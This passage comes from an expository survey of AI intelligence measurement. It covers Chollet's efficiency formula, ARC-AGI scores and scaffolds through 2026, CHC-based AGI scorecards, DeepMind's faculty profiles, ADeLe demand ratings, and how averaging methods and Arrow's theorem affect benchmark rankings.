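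Built-in knowledge lowers the specialist's score in two ways. It increases P, and it decreases GD because less of the solution remains to be found. The second effect is larger here. If GD were 0.1 for both systems, the gap would narrow, with the learner scoring 0.06 and the specialist 0.04.

Raising the threshold can reverse the ranking. If it rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the specialist scores about 0.05 and the learner, which never wins that often, scores zero. Chollet recommends comparing systems only at a level of skill that all of them can reach. That is fair to the learner, but it excludes the higher levels that a user may care about most.

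### Three differences from universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter add up the reward an agent collects, so an agent that performs well scores highly regardless of how it acquired its ability. Chollet measures how efficiently a system converts information into skill. The two measures overlap because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards, which also lowers its universal intelligence. Chollet separates the learning system from what it produces, which resembles Google DeepMind's advice to compare AIXI with a training algorithm rather than a trained model.

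Only Chollet's formula deducts for what a system knows at the start. Ned Block's lookup table would count as highly intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition but score close to zero on Chollet's, because it contains almost the whole solution from the beginning.

The measures also differ in scope. Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, whereas Chollet considers a human frame of reference necessary. He argues that even human intelligence is specialised, much like the human body. People evolved to run in the savanna and can also climb mountains and play basketball, but they could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Chollet concludes that, for now, we can meaningfully assess only tasks relevant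 to humans. His formula therefore includes the human judgement that Legg and Hutter tried to remove, in the choice of scope and in the value of each task.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly either, because P, E and GD all depend on Kolmogorov complexity. An evaluator would first have to know the shortest program that solves each task. The choice of reference machine also affects the score, particularly for short solutions, where a difference of 100 bits can be half the total. Chollet proposes that researchers look for a computable approximation and use it as a target when they build systems.

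### From the formula to ARC-AGI

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. In one puzzle, the change completes a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, including choosing the result's height and width. The test-taker has three attempts to get every cell right.

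The design tries to hold the terms of the formula constant instead of measuring them. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, to limit experience. To equalise priors, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to have from birth. Each of the 1,000 puzzles has its own rule, and 200 of the puzzles were secret, to require generalisation.

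The score, however, is just the share of puzzles solved, which measures skill. Chollet acknowledged that the test does not quantify generalisation difficulty and that nobody had shown that success on it predicts success at anything else. The test also limits only the experience a system gets during the test, so developers can train the system beforehand on as much data as they like.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced them with games that have no stated rules or goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) explains that the score compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with the number used by people new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This is closer to the formula because actions are a rough measure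 of experience. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a better test would count how much feedback a system needed. The score still doesn't account for what the system learned before the game.

### Scores up to the end of 2026

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores on the first test rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

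In December 2025, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. A system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later, four teams passed 85% on hidden puzzles in ARC Prize's annual contest. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Mowshowitz quotes a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026.

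On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from almost zero to almost 100% in under six months. Zeng and colleagues give the best verified result in March as 0.51%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.8% by July, and Claude Opus 5 soon raised it to 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. That score was on the adapted scaffold. The model scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

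These systems also learn the games quickly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who finished a level, drawn from roughly 500 members of the public. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

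ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

### A model or a whole system?

The two scaffolds differ mainly in memory. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work available. OpenAI had pressed for these changes in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model's weights are the same in both columns of the table below.

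| Model | Standard scaffold | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% with OpenAI's settings |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% with the adapter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% with the adapter |

The 99.9% and the figure from the standard setup both describe a system made of a model and a scaffold, since no model can play without software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the 99.9% to the scaffold, which the article calls a harness.

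ARC Prize now reports both figures because the standard scaffold compares models through an identical interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Chollet similarly told The Decoder's readers in July that he accepts different settings for different providers if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

The standard score seems to depend heavily on how well a model keeps its own notes. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. In ARC Prize's comparison, the adapted runs were also faster and used about half as many tokens on the games that both setups solved. But scores with the adapter no longer separate the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra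 by 7.6 points on the standard scaffold and by 0.1 on the adapted one.

In Chollet's formula, any knowledge about the task that a scaffold contains counts as priors (P), because the scaffold is part of the system before training starts. Memory that works for any long conversation contains nothing about a particular game, so it should add little to P. Schema, the scaffold built by Zeng and colleagues, is more specialised. It makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program's predictions and use the program to plan its moves. This suits predictable games especially well. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%, although the team reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

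Scaffolds also matter for smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Each agent tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and saved the confirmed ones to files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. A buyer who wants to know how well a product adapts should therefore test the complete product.

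### Training for the test

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the early version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject. If a model has practised many similar puzzles, a high score may reflect that practice more than efficient learning.

ARC Prize replies that nobody can memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games in the hidden set. But a developer can still give a model practice with the format by making new games with keys, walls and moving obstacles. A model trained on them will start the hidden games with useful knowledge. Unlike the formula, the test does not penalise the model for that knowledge.

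Some researchers restrict the training data their own systems use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the tests are not yet saturated as measures of data efficiency. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, which had no prior training and used no outside data, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

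These systems resemble the learner in the worked example, and GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the specialist. It is unclear whether they are more intelligent than GPT-6.2 Astra in Chollet's sense. The answer depends partly on whether a language model's earlier training counts as priors or as experience. If it counts as priors, P cannot exceed 1, because P includes only information relevant to the task. If it counts as experience, E has no upper limit, and the model's score could be much lower. Chollet's formula assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, an assumption that does not fit a model trained once on a huge range of text and then used for many different tasks.

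### Whose priors?

Another objection is that the puzzles favour test-takers who see as humans do. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, point out that ARC treats connected cells as objects and colours as categories, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with these conventions. They propose Sudoku-like puzzles whose rules can be stated exactly, so that the experimenter can control what is new. Their small model solved 99% of puzzles with new combinations of familiar rules when given a description of the rules, and 95% when given two solved examples. When the test used rules whose components had never appeared together in training, the examples still helped but the description was worse than no information, a difference that a single score for "novel" puzzles would hide.

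Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate and that ARC may not capture it well. He keeps the human priors because the test is meant to compare machines with people. Those priors help, but they are far from sufficient. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built core knowledge into a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

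The definition may also be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research and says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

### Adaptation without a human standard

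In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skill, but they reject human generality as the goal. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to fill gaps where humans are incapable. They propose measuring it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

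Their main argument is that people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily. They say Chollet's phrase, "general" in a limited sense, is a contradiction in terms. They also consider Legg and Hutter's goal infeasible, since no system with finite resources can do well in all computable environments.

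Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is right about actual performance, but it also applies to any machine, including an adaptable one.

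Their criticisms apply more to the word "general" than to the formulas. Universal intelligence is a scale, so an agent can have more or less of it without doing well in every environment. Chollet's formula works for any chosen scope of tasks, and an evaluator could include tasks that no human can do. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are "important", just as Chollet's evaluator has to assign each task a value.

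Speed of adaptation is easier to measure than Chollet's ratio, but it does not adjust for prior knowledge. A system that has already practised a task will seem to adapt to it almost instantly. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to acquire broad knowledge of the world first, so that they can learn new tasks faster. This is a sensible way to build a useful machine, but an evaluator would need to know what went into its training to tell whether it learns efficiently or has seen similar tasks before.

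## Scores built from lists of human abilities

Chollet argued that, for now, we can meaningfully assess only tasks relevant to humans. If so, evaluators can take their list of tasks from psychologists, who have spent more than a century classifying human abilities. The evaluators then test a machine on each ability and either add up the results or report them separately.

The best-known list is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the model's three levels: the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model.

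### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHC model to score machines. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
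| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
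| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Within each domain, a model gets points mostly by passing thresholds. Science is worth 2 points, which a model gets if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology. The top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, an American test for school pupils taking university-level courses, is enough to show proficiency. Common sense is also worth 2 points, which a model gets only if it exceeds 85% on one benchmark and 80% on another without using a search engine. There is no partial credit, so a model that scores 84% on the first benchmark gets nothing, and raising that score from 86% to 99% adds no points.

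The total therefore barely reflects how far a model exceeds a threshold. Even GPT-6 Astra could not score higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already has all 10 points.

The definition lists tasks instead of fixing a dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for one particular test, but it also means that two graders can arrive at different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for its tradition of testing and its precise reference group, but points out that it also leaves open whether answering when prompted is enough.

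Visual and auditory processing accounted for 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or audio, so these points partly reflect new kinds of input and output. A deaf adult would also lose most of the auditory points, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

GPT-5's only domain score of zero is for long-term memory storage. Its weights were fixed after training, so it kept nothing from a conversation unless other software saved it. Developers work around this by putting long records into the model's prompt. They also add search tools, partly because models often state false facts from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness. Long prompts are expensive and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated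 context.

### When a weak domain caps the total

Adding up the domain scores lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this can mislead. A model with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for every domain. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but in their total, a low score in one domain doesn't reduce the points from the others.

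The strictest alternative is to report only the lowest domain score, which is zero for both models. A milder one is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would still make the result zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the maximum score. The table applies these rules to the published domain scores and to a hypothetical GPT-5 with 3 of the 10 points for memory storage.

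| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the domains | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, zero counts as a millionth | 0.2 | 15 | 54 |
| Geometric mean, zero counts as 1% | 9 | 39 | 54 |
| Worst domain | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A small improvement in memory adds 3 points to the sum and 39 to Fourati's version of the geometric mean. But Fourati's version depends heavily on the value that replaces a score of zero, and nobody has measured that value. GPT-5 scores 15 if its memory storage is set to a millionth of an adult's, and 39 if it is set to a hundredth.

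Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of rules, from the ordinary average to ones much harsher than the geometric mean. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5. Fourati defends the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This similarity is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. It has also probably not lasted, since the best models now get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-2, while a model with full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage would score only about 38% on Fourati's measure.

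Whether a weak domain should cap the overall score depends on the job. Running a month-long project requires memory of last week, but translating a letter doesn't. A single rule for combining the ten domain scores can't reflect this, whichever kind of mean it uses. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, presents the same framework and describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". For the same reason, that description shouldn't be taken too literally. The remaining 43 points could be much easier or much harder to gain than the first 57.

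In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals don't cover the current leading models. Newer models would probably score above zero in some of the areas where GPT-5 got no points. One of these is adaptation, which the definition tests with a card game where players have to infer the sorting rule from feedback. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, which also hides its rules.

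### Google DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a framework for Google DeepMind that has no overall score. Shane Legg, who had helped to define intelligence without reference to humans in 2007, is one of the authors. They list ten faculties, of which the first eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
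- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving, which combines several of the basic faculties
- social cognition, which does so in dealing with others

Burnell and colleagues do not list mathematics or speed as separate faculties. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want evaluators to measure it on every task.

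Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, varied in format and open to independent checks. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with an estimate of the uncertainty in each. New models would not shift these percentiles, since the comparison group is human. But once a system beats everyone in the sample on a faculty, its percentile can't rise any further even if the system improves.

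One of the profiles they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed figure) and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would. A system could therefore miss the standard and still be more evenly capable than most adults.

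The published profiles describe only hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the missing tests when they announced the framework in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

The two frameworks treat added software differently. Suppose a developer packages a model with a program that saves notes and retrieves them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a contortion that compensates for missing memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole package, including its built-in tools. The second approach is more useful to a buyer. But Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look everything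 up. They let the designers of each test decide how to handle such cases and insist that human participants get the same tools.

### Rating the questions

A percentile depends on the people in the sample, and a percentage of correct answers depends on how many hard questions the test contains. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates how much of each ability a question demands.

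It uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer, since familiar questions are easier and long ones leave more room for mistakes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

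Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. On a sample of questions, these ratings agreed well with those that five people settled on. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. The calculation groups the questions by their level on that scale, leaves out any that demand a higher level on another scale, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

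An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), shows why an ability score is more stable than a percentage. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If the test included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but Llama's ability score would still be 4.3. Scores above 5 are less certain, because the collection contains few good questions at that level and the curve relies partly on an artificial point that sets success at level 20 to zero.

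The profiles help explain results that seem contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities are between levels 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K questions require a level of 2 or less, while the hard OlymMATH questions require about 4 and sometimes 5.

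The ratings also show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their designers intended. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark's questions demand a wide range of levels of the abilities it is meant to test, and low levels of all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. One collection of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions vary most in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they demand.

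#### Predicting success on new questions

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. Given two randomly chosen questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, the program on average gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure, known as the AUROC, fell to 81% for kinds of task that the program had not seen in training and to 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

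A language model trained on the text of the questions also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but it fell to 79% on new tasks, and its score dropped much more on new benchmarks than that of the program that used ratings. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the ratings program.

An AUROC of 75% is good enough to help choose between models or flag risky questions, but the program ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. All the questions were text, and few involved acting over many steps, so the figures may not apply to AI agents.

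### Would a collection of programs pass?

All these methods assume that abilities defined by studying people are also useful for describing machines. Factor analysis of human scores finds only abilities in which people differ. Nearly all healthy adults remember what they talked about yesterday, so a test of this would hardly distinguish them, yet GPT-5 scores zero on this kind of memory. Conversely, people differ in how many digits they can keep in mind, while any computer can store millions.

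The 2025 version of the ADeLe paper says that working memory and processing speed are "not very insightful" for AI systems. These two domains make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total score. Leaving them out would raise GPT-5 from 57 to 62.5 and GPT-4 from 27 to 27.5, so the disagreement barely affects how the two models compare.

An older and more damaging objection is that a developer could build a separate part for each of the ten domains, much as Sanghi and Dowe did in their program for IQ tests. The parts might include a calculator, a speech recogniser and a database of past conversations. If each part passed its tests, the collection would score 100, but it might still fail at tasks its developer had not foreseen.

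Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They treat success on existing datasets as usually necessary but not sufficient, and tell evaluators to rephrase questions or write new ones. Many of their tasks also combine domains. Understanding a film, for example, requires sight, hearing and working memory. Burnell and colleagues say evaluators should judge what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. They point out that human brains have specialised modules too.

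Having separate parts doesn't disqualify a system. But secret questions and mixed tasks make a narrow collection of programs harder to build without ruling it out, because the ten kinds of ability are public and a developer can prepare for each of them.

Zhou and colleagues move further from the human model by not assuming that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. They treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could demand a lot of one and little of the other. Their *ADELE technical blog* justifies choosing the abilities in advance by proposing that humans, animals and machines share a moderate number of foundational abilities.

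The best evidence for the demand ratings is that they predict success on new benchmarks. They would probably predict the results of a collection of special-purpose programs badly, because its success depends on whether it has the right routine, however demanding the question is. The ratings predict the results of language models fairly well, which suggests that these models are not like Sanghi and Dowe's program.

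This is weaker evidence for the particular list of 18 scales. According to the 2025 version, six of the scales predict success almost as well as the full set. Much of the accuracy also comes from how unusual, long or guessable a question is, which are not abilities of the model.

Psychologists distinguish reasoning from accumulated knowledge in people, and a similar distinction seems to hold for language models. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improves in models trained to work through a problem step by step. Small models trained to imitate larger reasoning models keep much of the gain in reasoning but have less knowledge. The evidence for most other abilities is thinner. For example, the reasoning models were also better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two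 models, which is too few to show which abilities vary independently in machines.

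## Averaging benchmarks: normalisation, weights and rankings

Most published AI rankings combine scores from existing benchmarks with a short formula, rather than starting from a list of human abilities. The choice of formula can determine which model ranks first, even when everyone accepts the scores. Suppose model A scores 90% on one test and 30% on another, while model B scores 70% and 45%. Each model wins one test, so their overall order depends on how the scores are combined.

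### Five formulas, one set of scores

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by the number of tests:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{s_1+s_2+\cdots+s_n}{n}$$

Suppose model A scores 90 on one test and 30 on another, while model B scores 70 and 45. A's average is 60 and B's is 57.5, so A ranks first. GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks from 2018, ranked models by their average score, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the prevailing approach. Averaging assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Now suppose people average 50% on the second test, and its organisers start reporting scores as a percentage of the human result. For the same answers, A's 30 becomes 60 and B's 45 becomes 90, which puts B ahead by 80 to 75.

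Some leaderboards first correct for lucky guesses. If g is the score that pure guessing would earn, the corrected score is

$$s'=100\times\frac{s-g}{100-g}$$

so guessing earns 0 and a perfect result still earns 100. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used this correction in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. If B's better test is multiple choice with four options, g is 25 there. A's 30 shrinks to 6.7, B's 45 shrinks to 26.7, and the two models tie at 48.3. If both tests had four options, the correction would stretch both gaps by the same factor and A would stay ahead.

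Fourati applied the geometric mean to ten ability scores. For n tests it is

$$\text{geometric mean}=\sqrt[n]{s_1\times s_2\times\cdots\times s_n}$$

The geometric mean puts B first, 56.1 to 52.0, because it depends on ratios. B's score on the second test is 1.5 times A's, while A's score on the first is only 1.29 times B's. AI GameStore, the suite built from popular games, combines its results this way. Dividing the second test's scores by the human score would multiply both models' geometric means by the same factor, so B would stay first. Correcting for guesses changes the ratios because it subtracts from the scores, and B's lead grows from 4 points to 19.

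Mean win rate ignores the size of the scores. For each test it takes the share of rival models that a model beats, counting a tie as half, and then averages over the tests:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\text{rivals beaten on test }t}{\text{number of rivals}}$$

A and B each win one test, so both have a mean win rate of 50%. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, uses this rule. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numbers for search engines, uses the Borda count, which gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. Without ties, the Borda count ranks models in the same order as mean win rate.

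Pairwise ratings suit tasks that have no natural score, such as writing a good letter. A judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. A program finds the ratings that make all the observed results most likely. Elo's original method for chess instead updates the ratings after each game:

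$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+K\,(\text{result}-\text{expected result})$$

If Elo's update factor K is 32, beating an equally rated opponent raises a player's rating by 16 points. Because Elo updates ratings after each game, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. Fitting all the games jointly avoids this. Arena, the best-known AI leaderboard built on pairwise ratings, uses a Bradley–Terry fit, though people often call its ratings "Elo".

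*fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, shows that average rank, average win rate and Bradley–Terry ratings put models in the same order when every model is compared with every other equally often. Arena's voters see some pairs far more often than others, so the three methods can rank its models differently.

### How a third model changes the order

Adding a model to the leaderboard can break the tie between A and B, even if the new model is no better than either.

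| Models on the leaderboard | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% |
| A, B and C (scores 80 and 20) | 75% | 50% |
| A, B and D (scores 60 and 35) | 50% | 75% |

C does worse than A on both tests and D does worse than B on both, so nobody would have a reason to choose either. Suppose each test counts as one game between every pair of models. C scores between A and B on the first test, so adding it gives A three wins and B two. D scores between them on the second test and has the opposite effect. A's Bradley–Terry rating is 131 points above B's when C is added, and 131 points below it when D is added instead. Neither addition changes the arithmetic or geometric mean of A's or B's scores.

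Win rates lack a property that economists who study voting call "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found the same effect in real results. For questions on world history in HELM's version of MMLU, they took the 15 most accurate models and ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's. Gordienko and colleagues found such flips in 44 of 57 subjects. Models often rank differently on speed, brevity and accuracy, so flips are probably less common on leaderboards that combine only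 tests of ability.

A's developer could exploit this on a leaderboard that uses win rates. Releasing a slightly weaker version of A, roughly like C, would lift A above B.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. In the version for benchmarks, tests are the voters and models are the candidates. With at least three models and two tests, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

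- It works for every possible combination of test rankings.
- It produces a consistent overall ranking, in which X above Y and Y above Z imply X above Z.
- If every test ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each test orders X and Y.

Mean win rate fails the last condition. Majority voting between each pair of models satisfies it but can produce cycles. When three models were compared on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. No ranking is consistent with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of three criteria, however, so the figure shows that cycles are easy to find,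 but a typical leaderboard may not have one.

The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores and not just their order. But the mean depends on the tests having comparable units, which is why reporting one test relative to humans reversed the order of A and B. An evaluator who doesn't trust the units can use rankings, but the result then depends on which other models are included.

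Another option is to drop the first condition, since real tests don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings. Sometimes the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such rankings single-peaked, and majority voting on them yields a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues tried 83 sets of models with 42 sets of criteria. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every MMLU subject. A consistent majority ranking is therefore often possible, but an evaluator has to check each case.

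### Broad suites, unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem to breadth. They measure a suite's diversity by how differently its tests rank models, and its sensitivity by how much irrelevant changes affect the overall ranking. Such changes include adding weak models and altering the scoring in ways that shouldn't matter, according to *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the software that accompanies the work. The project covers seven suites that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and in both groups the more diverse suites were more sensitive.

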